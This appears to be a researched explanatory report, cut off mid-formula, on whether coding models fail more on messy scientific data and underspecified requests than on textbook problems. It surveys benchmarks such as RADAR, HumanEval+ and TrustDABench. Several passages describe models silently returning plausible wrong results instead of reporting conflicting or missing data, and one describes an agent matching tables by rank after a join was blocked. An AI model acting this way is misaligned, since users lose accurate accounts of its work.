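# Do coding models fail more on messy real data than on textbook problems?

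## Textbook cases, messy data and what it means to fail more

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn a request in plain English into a working program. Scientists use them to write code that reads data files, computes statistics and draws figures. A common complaint is that this code works on textbook problems but fails on data as it comes from an instrument, an archive or a hospital.

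In a textbook case, the task is fully stated, the input is clean and the standard method solves the problem. A messy boundary is a place where real input departs from the textbook case because of a missing or invalid value, an unstated rule, an unusual condition or an irregular format. Whether models fail more at messy boundaries depends on what counts as a failure and what one compares the failures with.

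### How a model's code is graded

Researchers mostly grade a model's code by running it. In HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. One problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. According to *Unmask the State* (2026), the grader runs the finished function against hidden tests, which the model never sees. The model earns credit only if every test passes. A wrong output, a crash or a timeout scores zero. The pass rate is the share of tasks for which a model's code passes all the tests, on one attempt unless a study allows more.

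A passing result is only as reliable as the tests. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined models' repairs to programs after a software library had changed, and found 297 wrong programs that had passed typical tests. One further input, drawn from the library's release notes, exposed all but 31. Such an input is often an edge case, a permitted or foreseeable input at the limit of what a program must handle. An empty list would be an edge case for the HumanEval problem above.

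Data analysis usually calls for a number, so the grader compares the program's output with a stored reference answer. Studies differ in how close the two must be. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about tables, required an exact match for text and whole numbers but let decimals differ by one unit in the last place. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) accepted only numerical files that matched the reference bit for bit. Hidden tests and reference answers are both test oracles, a general term for any way of deciding whether a program's output is right. Research code often has no oracle, because people write it to find a number that nobody yet knows.

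A coding agent is a language model that can run code, read the output and revise its work over several steps. This helps greatly with arithmetic on tables. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly answered 17.0 per cent of Gu and colleagues' questions about clean tables when it had to reason in text, and 98.1 per cent when it had a Python session. An agent can also repair its own crashes, because a crash produces an error message, but a wrong number doesn't produce one. Zhou and colleagues returned 111 crashed scripts and their error messages to the models that wrote them, for up to three rounds of repair. Afterwards, 61 of the scripts ran to the end, but only 6 of those gave the right answer, while 39 gave a wrong answer that looked right.

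### How files record a missing value

When a sensor fails or a patient skips an appointment, the table still has a place for the value, and something has to go there. A spreadsheet may simply leave the cell blank. Numerical software often uses NaN, short for "not a number", a special value that spreads through arithmetic: add anything to NaN and the result is NaN. Unidata's *Best Practices for Data providers* (2012) suggests NaN for decimal data partly for this reason. (Unidata maintains NetCDF, a file format in wide use for climate and ocean data.)

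Pandas, a popular Python library for tables, skips missing values by default when it takes a mean and treats them as zero when it takes a sum, according to *Working with missing data* in its manual. The sum of a column with no data is therefore zero.

Many scientific files use a fill value instead, a number such as -999 that means "no data here". Unidata's *Fill Values* gives the example of a sea-surface temperature file, which needs a value for points over land. The file's author can declare the number in an attribute called `_FillValue` so that other software recognises it. Practice varies, though. The CF Conventions, a shared set of rules for climate files, list five attributes that can indicate missing data, some of which set a valid range so that anything outside it counts as missing. A working group at NASA Earthdata recommends a fill value outside the valid range and warns against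 zero because it looks too much like a real measurement. The group also advises against NaN, which Unidata had suggested.

A mask is an array that marks which entries of another array count in a calculation. The documentation of NumPy, Python's basic array library, describes a masked array as an ordinary array paired with a mask that records whether each element is valid. *Vectorizer* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) explains that sums and means then skip the masked elements. In NumPy, "true" in the mask means "leave this element out", but in the small programming language that Liu and colleagues designed for rewriting NumPy code, it means "keep it". A programmer who confuses the two conventions will average the elements that should have been left out.

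### Two senses of "boundary"

Programmers call the limit of an input's range a "boundary". Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, describe a function that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to expand a range such as "2-5" into the whole numbers from 2 to 5. The code handled ordinary ranges and rejected the reversed range "5-1" with a clear message. But it crashed with an obscure error on an empty string, on the malformed "1-2-3" and on "-3-5", which has a negative bound.

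In the physical sciences, a boundary is the edge of a physical domain, such as a coastline, the surface of the sea or the wall of a pipe. A quantity may stop existing there, or a different equation may apply. A program can go wrong near a coast even when every number is valid, because a grid cell that straddles the shore is part sea and part land.

### One average, four answers

Suppose a researcher wants the mean ocean surface temperature from a grid with four cells. One cell, at latitude 60, reads 10 degrees Celsius, and another, at the equator, reads 20. The third contains the fill value -999. The fourth is on land and reads 30, because the file stores surface temperatures for both land and ocean.

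| What the program does | Calculation | Mean (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all four cells | (10 + 20 − 999 + 30) / 4 | −234.75 |
| Drops the fill value | (10 + 20 + 30) / 3 | 20 |
| Drops the land cell too | (10 + 20) / 2 | 15 |
| Also weights each cell by its area | (0.5 × 10 + 1 × 20) / (0.5 + 1) | 16.7 |

The right answer is 16.7, which weights each cell by its area. On a grid with regular steps of latitude and longitude, cells get narrower towards the poles. Hauser's tutorial for the Python library xarray, *Compare weighted and unweighted mean temperature*, uses the cosine of the latitude as a stand-in for cell area. The cosine is 1 at the equator and 0.5 at latitude 60, so the cold cell covers half as much sea as the warm one and should count half as much. According to a course notebook from the University at Albany, an average over cells of unequal size is scientifically invalid without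 such weights.

An ocean temperature of −234.75 degrees is obviously wrong, since it is colder than liquid nitrogen. But 20 and 15 are both plausible sea temperatures, so the researcher can't tell from either number that a land cell got in or that the weights are missing. How visible the mistake is can also depend on how the file stores the missing value. If the fill value is zero, the careless average over all four cells is 15. If it is NaN, an ordinary NumPy mean returns NaN and the researcher knows at once that something is wrong, while pandas skips the missing value and returns 20.

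A silent failure is code that runs without an error message and returns a wrong result. Strictly, −234.75 qualifies too, but one look at the output is enough to catch it. Zhou and colleagues graded such output separately, as an "obvious failure", and kept "silent failure" for plausible output with wrong numbers, which matters most for research. In one of their runs, GPT-5 computed the water balance of several river basins but ignored the fraction of each grid cell that was land. It therefore counted coastal cells at full size, including the sea, which pulled the basin averages towards zero. The averages were still within 1–2 per cent of the reference, and the polished figure would have passed a visual check, but a right-or-wrong score gives this run a zero, the same as a crash.

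### Three readings of the question

In the weakest sense, "fail more" means that a model fails more often on messy input than it does on clean input. A paired comparison tests this by running the same model on a clean and a messy version of each task and looking at the tasks where the two results differ. Gu and colleagues created such pairs by damaging clean tables with a short program, and they computed the reference answers from correctly repaired copies. With code execution, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered every question about the clean tables and 41.1 per cent of those about tables with contradictory entries. The gap is large, but o4-mini dates from 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since.

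Paired comparisons have their own pitfalls. If a researcher keeps only the tasks that a model solved on clean data, as Gu and colleagues did in one of their analyses, some of the later drop may be due to chance, because the model might also have failed a few of those tasks on a second clean attempt. The kind of mess matters too. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) planted defects in public transport data because clean data would reward a model for copying its input. Along with duplicates and blanks, the data includes the time 25:10:00, which looks like a typing error. It is valid in GTFS, the timetable format, because a service day can run past midnight, so a program that removes it damages good data.

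People who make the complaint usually also mean that a competent person would have done better. To support that claim, a study would have to give people and models the same tasks, files and tools and comparable time, and choose the tasks without favoring either group. The main results in *RADAR* contain no human scores, and Gu and colleagues encouraged the experts who wrote the tasks to think of failures that leading models struggle with. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses in models, but it would bias any comparison with people against the models.

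People would probably make mistakes too. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, a proposal for making Earth-science data safer for agents to use, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that humans make some of the same mistakes with grids and masks. They worry about scale, because an agent can repeat one mistake across a thousand analyses with no colleague watching. That would be a good reason for caution even if agents and people had identical error rates, so it can't replace a measurement of those rates.

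The claim can also be read causally, to mean that the messiness itself produces the gap. This reading is the hardest to establish, because messy tasks also tend to be longer and vaguer. The ocean average takes one step on a clean grid of equal cells and about four on the messy one. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, independently, would get all four right only 81 per cent of the time. Its success rate would be 14 points lower on the messy grid even if it had no particular trouble with fill values or masks. To rule out the number of steps as the cause, an experiment needs a clean task with as many steps as the messy one.

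Vague instructions need a different control, which is to keep the input messy but state the rules in full. Haeri and Ghelichi gave the model that wrote the code only a short request, then judged the code by hidden tests that covered cases the request had left open. A failure there may reflect poor judgement about unusual input or a rule the model had no way of knowing. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) focused on this problem and tested code models on ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete task descriptions. If stating the rules in full closes the gap between messy and textbook problems, missing information was the cause. *RADAR* partly applies this control, since its questions have one correct answer and its instructions warn the model about every type of defect it may meet. However, a damaged table still takes more work than a clean one, so the objection about extra steps remains.

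Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to data. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) traced a 10.7-point drop in one model's score to one pattern in its code, with no change in the model's grasp of the science. When instructed to return only code, the model wrote functions that required several arguments and gave them no default values, so the programs stopped before calculating anything.

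### Four kinds of messy boundary

Bad values in tables are the most familiar kind of messy data. Gu and colleagues list blank cells, placeholders such as 9999, outliers such as a resting heart rate of 220, mixed formats, and contradictions such as a journey that ends before it starts. Each is a data artifact, a defect in the dataset itself, and a careful reader can often spot it by checking the other columns.

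Failures caused by unstated input rules are harder to attribute to the data. An empty string or a reversed range may be valid input. Only the specification, the full set of rules for what a program must do, including on invalid input, can determine what should happen.

Physical conditions can rule out the standard method even when the request is complete and every input value is valid. For instance, a numerical scheme that assumes smooth flow can fail at a shock wave. The output can still look plausible, as Rushdi found in *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, where models' plausible-looking numerical solutions for systems that change over time could violate conservation laws by orders of magnitude.

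Scientific files from an archive have the same problems as the ocean grid: fill values, masks, and cell areas that may be in a separate file. Some formats also have to be decoded. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite GRIB, a weather data format that a program can interpret only with code tables that the World Meteorological Organization maintains outside the file.

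## Missing, invalid and contradictory values in tables

RADAR, the Google benchmark behind the o4-mini scores above, is the closest thing to a controlled test of the complaint about messy data. Gu and colleagues compared clean and damaged versions of the same tables, so any difference in scores must come from the damage, the extra work it causes, or chance.

### How RADAR damages a table

Twelve data science experts gathered 27 public tables, on subjects from taxi rides to nurses' pay, and wrote 53 questions about them. They chose tables with at least 500 rows and cleaned them by hand where necessary. For each question, a team of experts then wrote one program that computes the answer and up to five others that each add a different type of data artifact to the table.

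Each damaging program produces two tables. The model works from the perturbed table, which contains the artifacts. The recovered table shows the data after a correct repair, which restores the true value if it can be worked out from other cells and otherwise deletes the row. The reference answer comes from the recovered table. Gu and colleagues illustrate the method with taxi rides and the average fare per mile. In the version below, a fare of 28.75 dollars has been changed to −1.

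| Ride | Miles | Fare, clean table | Fare, perturbed table | Fare, recovered table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 18.50 | 18.50 | 18.50 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 28.75 | −1 | (row deleted) |
| Average fare per mile | | 3.55 | 2.13 | 3.27 |

The third fare can't be recovered from the rest of the table, so the reference answer is 3.27, not the original 3.55. A program that averages all three rows returns 2.13, a plausible but wrong answer. The experts designed every perturbation to have this effect. If f is the program that computes the answer to question Q, then f(Q, perturbed table) must either be undefined or differ from f(Q, recovered table). For example, if a question is about rides longer than six miles, the damage must affect some of those rides. In the real tables, the damage affects at least one cell and at most 10 per cent of the rows, and each table has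 only one type of artifact.

RADAR measures how well models handle artifacts after a warning, which a researcher who simply asks for an average does not give. Its instructions list all five types of artifact, with examples such as −1 and 9999, and tell models to repair flawed values where the data allows it and otherwise to discard the row. A model working as a coding agent is also given the whole table and can run Python for up to five steps.

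### Scores on clean and damaged tables

Gu and colleagues tested nine models on 313 tables, each with ten columns and roughly the same amount of text. The percentage scores for four of the models with Python were as follows.

| Model | Clean | Missing values | Bad values | Outliers | Inconsistent formatting | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
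| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| o3-mini | 75.5 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 33.3 | 79.2 | 25.0 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

o4-mini made no mistakes on the clean tables and lost at least 16 points on every type of damage. Gu and colleagues summarise its result as a drop of 59 per cent on perturbed tables, but that figure matches only the column for contradictions. The average drop over the five types is about 38 points.

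A high score on clean tables did not reliably predict a high score on flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 15 per cent of the clean tables wrong, but it handled missing values better than any other model, and its score fell by only 11 points on those tables. GPT-4.1 was almost perfect on clean tables, and its score fell by 60 points when values were missing. The only exception to the general decline was o3-mini, which did slightly better on inconsistently formatted tables than on clean ones. With 53 tables in each group, that difference is two tables and is probably due to chance.

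Some of the failures have little to do with the artifacts. In one transcript, o4-mini correctly computed an average of 52,786 nurses per state in Python, then redid the calculation without Python and submitted 51,738. The wrong answer counts as a failure on missing values. The warning can also cause errors on clean tables. When Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated a moving object's average speed from flawless data, it applied a standard rule for removing outliers and threw out good measurements. Such mistakes lower the clean score and make the gap look smaller than it is.

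Table size doesn't explain the gap either. On a subset of ten questions, Gu and colleagues varied the tables from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments models read). Accuracy hardly changed with Python, but without it accuracy fell almost to zero on the largest tables.

### Why deleting a row is easier than recovering a value

Gu and colleagues also grouped the damaged tables by the repair they needed, leaving out those with inconsistent formatting. With Python, o4-mini scored 67.6 per cent on the 105 tables that needed rows deleted and 44.8 per cent on the 102 where it had to work out the true value from other cells. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.7 and 31.4 per cent. The gap was only six points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and under two for o3-mini. When the same four models reasoned in text alone, neither kind of repair was consistently easier, so the advantage of deletion seems to come from Python.

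This is probably because deletion works the same way on any table. Pandas can remove every row with a blank cell in one command, whether the table holds taxi rides or medical records. In the transcripts, models run routines like this without working out what was wrong with the particular table. Recovering a value requires knowing how the columns and rows relate. For example, a missing body mass index can be calculated from height and weight, but whoever writes the program has to notice that the table includes both and know the formula.

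GPT-4.1 failed one question even though it found all the invalid values. The question was the average age of Olympic gold medallists, and three of the ages were recorded as −1. GPT-4.1 replaced each one with the average age at which that athlete had won other gold medals. But it didn't need to estimate the ages, because other rows listed the correct ones for the same athletes at the same Games.

Always deleting bad rows would be the right policy on 105 of these tables and the wrong one on 102. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two groups contain different questions and artifacts, and the recovery questions may be harder for other reasons. Still, it suggests that a user should be more suspicious of a repaired value than of a deleted row, provided the deletion was justified.

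### How much of the gap is extra work

The extra steps that a damaged table requires may explain only part of RADAR's gap. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, as in the ocean example, three or four extra steps would lower the success rate by 14 to 19 points, which is close to what o4-mini lost on outliers and formatting. Its loss on contradictions would take about 17 extra steps, so contradictory entries seem to be hard in themselves, at least for o4-mini.

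Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, separated finding errors from repairing them. For 154 of RADAR's damaged tables, four paid undergraduates recorded every bad cell that could affect the answer, along with the correct repair. Two of them checked each table independently, and one of the paper's authors settled disagreements. Three newer models, GPT-5 Mini, Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5, then answered each question from the original table, from a copy with the bad cells marked as errors, and from a copy with those cells repaired.

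Marking the bad values made little difference, and the changes were statistically uncertain. Repairing the tables raised accuracy with Python by 39.0 to 59.1 points over the marked ones. Most of the difficulty in these experiments therefore lies in deciding what to do with bad values rather than finding them. However, the markers were text inside the cells, so a program had to remove them before it could treat the column as numbers, which may have cancelled some of their benefit.

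The models also overlooked errors. Zhang and colleagues moved the bad rows to different places in 60 of the tables without changing any values, so the question, the answer and the number of steps stayed the same. Without Python, GPT-5 Mini found all the relevant bad rows 43.9 per cent of the time when they were near the top and 60.6 per cent when they were near the bottom. Spreading the bad rows out instead of keeping them together lowered the rate for all three models, by 8 to 16 points. With Python, GPT-5 Mini's rate rose only from 68.9 to 72.2 per cent as the rows moved down. Row order does not affect whether a value is wrong, so these misses come from how the models read long tables rather than from ignorance of data.

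A better procedure recovers some of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had each model inspect five shuffled copies of a table, merged the lists of suspected errors, and added written guidance on when to correct a value, delete a row or leave the data alone. On all 313 tables, this raised the accuracy of five models by 3.8 to 18.5 points, though one model's gain could be due to chance. With the same list of suspected errors, Qwen Plus scored 6.4 points higher when given the detailed guidance than when given a general description of the permitted repairs.

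Neither study includes a clean task with as many steps as the damaged one, so the objection about extra work still stands in part.

### One accepted repair and no human score

RADAR accepts only one repair for each damaged table. An analyst who fills a gap with a sensible estimate gets the question wrong if the reference deletes the row. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out cases with several plausible corrections, and note that the same method could accept more than one recovered table. The instructions are to recover what the data supports and discard the rest, so most departures from the reference are probably mistakes, but it is unknown how many of the lost points come from defensible alternatives. The later experiment has the same limitation. Its repaired tables contain the reviewers' repairs, and a model given a marked table had to arrive at equivalent repairs.

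In 13 of the 154 damaged tables, the undergraduate reviewers found no verifiable error that could affect the answer, although every perturbation was supposed to change the result of the simple calculation. A model may therefore lose points on about one damaged table in twelve for missing something that careful people couldn't identify either.

The reviewers' annotations are the closest substitute for a human baseline. The reviewers worked in pairs with a third person to settle disputes, could check their results against the reference answer, and received no score. Their work shows that people can repair most of these tables under good conditions, but not how often one analyst, working alone and in a hurry, would get the same 154 questions right. No study in this line of work has yet directly tested the claim that models do worse than competent people on damaged tables.

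### Newer models and tables beyond repair

The original RADAR experiments used models from 2025. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments in August and September 2026, but none of the five models they tested was among the strongest at the time.

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on more capable models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five others. The tables were damaged beyond repair. In some cases a necessary column, file or set of values was missing. In others, the table gave two irreconcilable values for the same fact, or two different columns had the same heading. The wording of the question didn't change, so the right response was to stop and explain the problem. A refusal with the correct reason earned a full point, and a response that mentioned the problem but answered anyway earned half a point.

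GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 24.2 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13.6 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 7.0 per cent. Across all eight models, the score was 16.5 per cent when information was missing and 0.5 per cent when it conflicted. Contradictions were also the hardest artifacts for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in 2025, so this weakness has persisted across at least one generation of models.

The low scores may understate how often the models detected problems in the tables. The questions came from ordinary benchmarks in which every question has an answer, so answering is a reasonable default for a model. Another language model graded the refusals, and a response that quietly chose one of two conflicting values scored zero whether or not the model had detected the conflict. When Shi and colleagues warned the models about possible damage, scores rose considerably, especially for the stronger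 models, but stayed low overall.

Current models cope fairly well with data in an unfamiliar arrangement, as long as the data is complete and consistent. In the same experiments, Shi and colleagues also changed tables in ways that left the answer intact, such as shuffling rows, converting units or splitting one table into several. Claude Sonnet 5 then failed 9.1 per cent of the questions it had solved with the original tables, and GPT-5.5 failed 13.2 per cent. Some of those failures would have happened on a second attempt even if the tables hadn't changed. For every model, the most damaging change was adding rows explicitly labelled as non-observations. Shuffling rows or columns did comparatively little harm.

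### Unable to handle the problem, or not looking for it

A model may fail on bad data because it never checks for it, or because it can't handle a bad value even after identifying it. A user can fix the first problem by adding a sentence to the prompt, but the second requires a better model or a person. RADAR already instructs models to look for bad data, and Zhang and colleagues' markers showed which cells were bad, so the models in those experiments failed largely because they couldn't repair the data. Neither experiment measured how often a model checks a table without being told to.

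*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, a 2026 study of data preparation by Chen and Arifuzzaman, used ten real datasets, including streamflow records, climate series and a registry of business loans. Each had known hazards, such as unconverted units or incomplete coverage. One version of every task described only the job to do, while other versions named a particular hazard. The grading program checked the output data against correct values and separately searched the agent's written answer for a mention of the hazard, so an agent could earn credit for a warning even if its numbers were wrong.

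The paper's example of why the warning matters is a file on the S&P 500 share index that stores all the member companies for a date in one cell, separated by commas. A program that expects one company per column may crash, and then someone will investigate. If it instead reads only the first company in each cell without raising an error, it produces a normal-looking table of returns that tracks a single stock.

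Chen and Arifuzzaman then kept the model the same and changed the procedure. In the usual procedure, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, read files and ran code until it submitted an answer. In the new one, it first wrote a short plan with the goals, the likely input files and the points the answer should address. After the model submitted its answer, a checking step reviewed it and could send it back for correction. The new procedure contained no information about the particular datasets.

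With the procedure, the share of relevant hazards that Haiku mentioned rose from 0.74 to 0.90. It rose from 0.57 to 0.74 on tasks that named no hazard and from 0.76 to 0.93 on tasks that named one. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.85 overall without the procedure. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure in data preparation is largely a problem of elicitation, meaning that the model has the ability but nothing prompts it to use it.

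Haiku's average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the new procedure included a more tolerant reader for submissions. In 15 per cent of Haiku's ordinary runs, the grading program had rejected an acceptable answer because it was inside one unnecessary layer of formatting. According to the paper, the tolerant reader contributed 0.087 of the 0.181 gain, planning contributed 0.103, and the checking and correction step added only 0.011. These contributions add up to more than the total gain because a few tasks got worse. The archived runs don't show how much the tolerant reader also contributed to the rise in hazard warnings.

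Asking a model to look for problems in the data helps when the model is capable enough to act on the request and the problem is of a kind it recognises. Haiku and Sonnet almost always mentioned unit conversions, but together they missed a mismatch between a file and its documentation in 36 of 37 cases. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing from the procedure. GPT-4o-mini ran out of room for text, and Flash-Lite, which stopped after a couple of steps in the ordinary condition, followed instructions too poorly to use the plan.

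These findings are compatible with RADAR's low scores, because Chen and Arifuzzaman gave credit for mentioning a problem, while Gu and colleagues gave credit only for the exact number that follows from the correct repair. With just a reminder, a model may well report that a column looks wrong but still choose the wrong fix. A reported problem is already useful to a researcher, who can then decide how to repair it.

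Software outside the model can also do some of the checking. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a system, confusingly also called RADAR, that inspects each of an agent's operations during a task. In one case it blocked an attempt to join two tables that had no shared key, and the agent then matched the entries by rank. On 1,054 data-analysis tasks, the system produced 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, an existing agent. That is 29 per cent fewer, but more than a quarter of the tasks still ended in a plausible wrong answer.

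### Old data with the date in plain sight

An outdated value is a useful test of whether models check the data, because the number itself is valid and only its date shows that it is outdated. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports an experiment in which five agents received identical, sometimes faulty, responses from their tools. When asked for India's current population, three agents presented a figure from the 2011 census as current, even though the data included the year. The other two read the year and returned the latest figure, so language models can do this task.

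All five agents did worst on faults like this one, which produce no error message. The best agent, from DeepSeek, handled 29 of the 40 such cases and 76 of the 80 others. The weakest, a Llama model, handled 13 of the 40 and 64 of the 80.

Jamie Twiss, in a guest article for IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, argued that coding assistants are getting worse in this respect. According to hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026), Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that referred to a column that didn't exist. No change to the code could supply the missing data. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add a check for it, but Twiss complains that newer assistants increasingly write code that runs without an error and is subtly wrong. This small test used a single impossible request and one company's models, so it can illustrate a failure but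 can't establish a trend. Shi and colleagues' much larger experiment, which included tables with a necessary column removed, confirms that models from 2026 usually proceed anyway, but it didn't include older models for comparison.

### Bad data that the model has no way to recognise

Sometimes an agent cannot detect a bad value, however capable or careful it is. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) tested agents on deciding how much stock to order when the best quantity depends on the unit price. In some cases the price was months out of date. The agents could not tell, because the price looked ordinary and its date was in the metadata (the separate record of where a value came from and when), which they never saw.

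The test covered four Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the far more expensive Fable 5. With corrupted data, Haiku placed a costly wrong order in 60 per cent of cases and Fable 5 in 62 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. None of the four reported a problem with the data. The threshold for a costly order was low, at half a per cent above the cost of the right one, and higher thresholds would lower the rate to about a third.

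The flat result follows almost entirely from the design. Let q(c) be the best order at unit price c, and C(q) the true cost of ordering q. An agent that orders perfectly for a wrong price w then loses C(q(w)) − C(q(c)), whichever model does the ordering. This formula predicted the measured error rates to within 1.5 percentage points on average. A careful human buyer with the same screen would have placed the same orders. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 5 ignored the price when its instructions didn't explain how to use it, and so avoided the error completely. With an explicit ordering rule, it placed costly orders in 42 per cent of the corrupted cases.

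One type of corruption, in which a newer record had replaced the price, complicates this reading because the contradiction between the two records was visible in the data. A checker that read only the visible records caught all 100 such cases. If the ordering agents could also see both records, they reported nothing because they didn't check for contradictions.

Besanson also tested a program that reads the metadata before the agent acts. It caught all 100 outdated prices, while the checker without metadata caught none. But neither caught any of the plausible outliers or the prices whose unit had silently changed, because nobody had written a rule for them. Besanson had predicted that the program would prevent at least 80 per cent of the total loss. It prevented none overall, since the changed units accounted for 83 per cent of the recoverable loss.

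## Input rules the request leaves out, and the tests that catch them

Code can also fail on unusual but undamaged input, and a short list of tests will often miss the mistake. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* by expanding HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764.1. ChatGPT proposed around 30 new inputs for each of the 164 problems, and a program altered these slightly to produce hundreds more. GPT-4's pass rate was 88.4 per cent on the original tests and 76.2 per cent on the expanded set, HumanEval+. One problem asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's code passed every original test for this problem, even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python type that doesn't keep its elements in order.

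The extra tests contain only valid input. Liu and colleagues wrote preconditions for 83 of the problems, such as a requirement that a number be positive, and discarded any input that broke them, because it would be unreasonable to grade a model on behaviour that the problem leaves undefined. They also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's human-written reference solutions. Five of those failed on edge cases such as an empty list, so people make this kind of mistake too.

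The leading models score 95 per cent or more on HumanEval, so it no longer separates them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the dataset. HumanEval+, which has a longer test suite, is not much harder for these models. Haeri and Ghelichi tried five recent models on 24 of its problems and found bugs in 22 of 360 drafts. Most of the bugs were ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stops one number too early. Current models therefore rarely fail on edge cases when the problem is fully stated and the input is valid.

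### Requests that sound complete

For their main experiment, Haeri and Ghelichi, two researchers at TD Bank in Toronto, wrote 18 small tasks with short requests that cover normal use but leave out some of the rules for unusual input. In one task, the model restricts a number to a given range, and in another it splits a sum of money into nearly equal parts. Each task has a specification of three to five rules, which the model writing the code never sees, and the hidden tests cover more than those rules.

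Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three drafts for each of eight core tasks, and 30 of the 48 drafts (62 per cent) were wrong. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 got 46 per cent wrong. All three models got every draft wrong on four further tasks, which the researchers had held back to check the result. The researchers also set eight comparison tasks whose difficulty lies in the algorithm, such as encoding text with a Caesar cipher. None of the 45 valid drafts for those tasks contained a bug.

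The 62 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. All six drafts were wrong on five of the eight core tasks and right on the other three. A different mix of tasks could have produced almost any rate, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would fail on a typical request.

### Two broken rules

Restricting a number to a range is called clamping. One model's draft was a single line:

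```python
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    return max(lo, min(x, hi))
```

With limits of 0 and 10, the draft correctly leaves 5 unchanged and turns 12 into 10. The specification also says the function must raise an error (stop with a message) if the lower limit is above the upper one, but the draft doesn't check for this. If someone swaps the limits and calls `clamp(5, 10, 0)`, the inner step picks the smaller of 5 and 0, which is 0, and the outer step picks the larger of 10 and 0, so the function returns 10 instead of raising an error.

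The function now returns 10 for every x. The inner step never produces more than 0, so the outer step always picks 10. A researcher who swapped the limits while cleaning a column of temperatures would get the same number in every row and no error message.

The money task requires an error when the number of people is zero. The model's draft checks for this case, but it returns an empty list when the number is zero or negative. Haeri and Ghelichi count this as a skipped rule, like the missing check in the clamp function. It looks more like a different choice about the same edge case. An empty list is a defensible answer when there is nobody to pay, but it is also risky because the shares should add up to the original sum, and an empty list adds up to zero even if there were ten cents to split.

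### What the test writer needs to know

The researchers then had Sonnet 4.6 write tests for the drafts without seeing the code. The tests were meant to catch the 30 wrong drafts of the core tasks. Most conditions differed only in the instructions Sonnet received, and in these it wrote as many tests as the task had rules.

| What the test writer received | Wrong drafts caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
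| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request, with an instruction to list the required behaviours first | 2 |
| The request, with an instruction to test invalid input and edge cases | 18 |
| The request, with an instruction to write property-based tests | 28 |
| The request and the specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

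Property-based tests feed a program many random inputs and check general statements about the output, for example that a sorting function always returns a list in order. The drafts failed only where they should have raised an error, and the plain tests caught none of these failures because no plain test expected an error.

Sonnet then repaired the code using the failed tests. Without any tests, 38 per cent of the core drafts were right. After one round of repair, the share was still 38 per cent with plain tests, but 60 per cent with tests of invalid input and edge cases, and 100 per cent with tests from the list of rules. Sonnet fully repaired only 11 of the 18 wrong drafts that the edge-case tests caught, because a draft can break several rules and the tests covered only some of them.

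### Why the rules matter more than the number of tests

The test writer that planned its own list of behaviours caught 2 drafts, while the one that read the rules in an ordinary paragraph caught 27. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the information in the specification, and little from planning or structure. A list with one test per rule caught the last three drafts, all from the money task. The paragraph had included the relevant rule, but the test writer hadn't written a test for it that exposed the bug.

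A test written from a rule can still miss a bug. One held-back task is to cut a list into chunks of a given size, and its rule requires a size of at least 1. The test writer tried a size of 0, which already caused an error in the draft, and so missed a bug that appears at −1. On the held-back tasks, tests written from the rules caught 9 wrong drafts out of 12.

The choice of rules matters too. Haeri and Ghelichi gave the test writer increasingly large portions of each specification. In the usual order, which tends to put rules about invalid input last, tests written from one rule caught no bugs, and tests written from half the rules caught 30 per cent. When the rules about invalid input came first, tests written from one rule caught 70 per cent of the bugs, and tests written from half the rules caught them all.

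Repeated attempts don't make up for a missing rule. For six tasks based on published standards, such as the format of internet addresses and the check digit in a book's ISBN, the researchers combined up to eight independent sets of edge-case tests. One set caught 9 of 29 wrong drafts, or 31 per cent, and two sets caught 15, or 52 per cent. If every bug had the same 31 per cent chance of being caught by each new set, eight sets would catch

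1 − (1 − 0.31)⁸ = 0.95,

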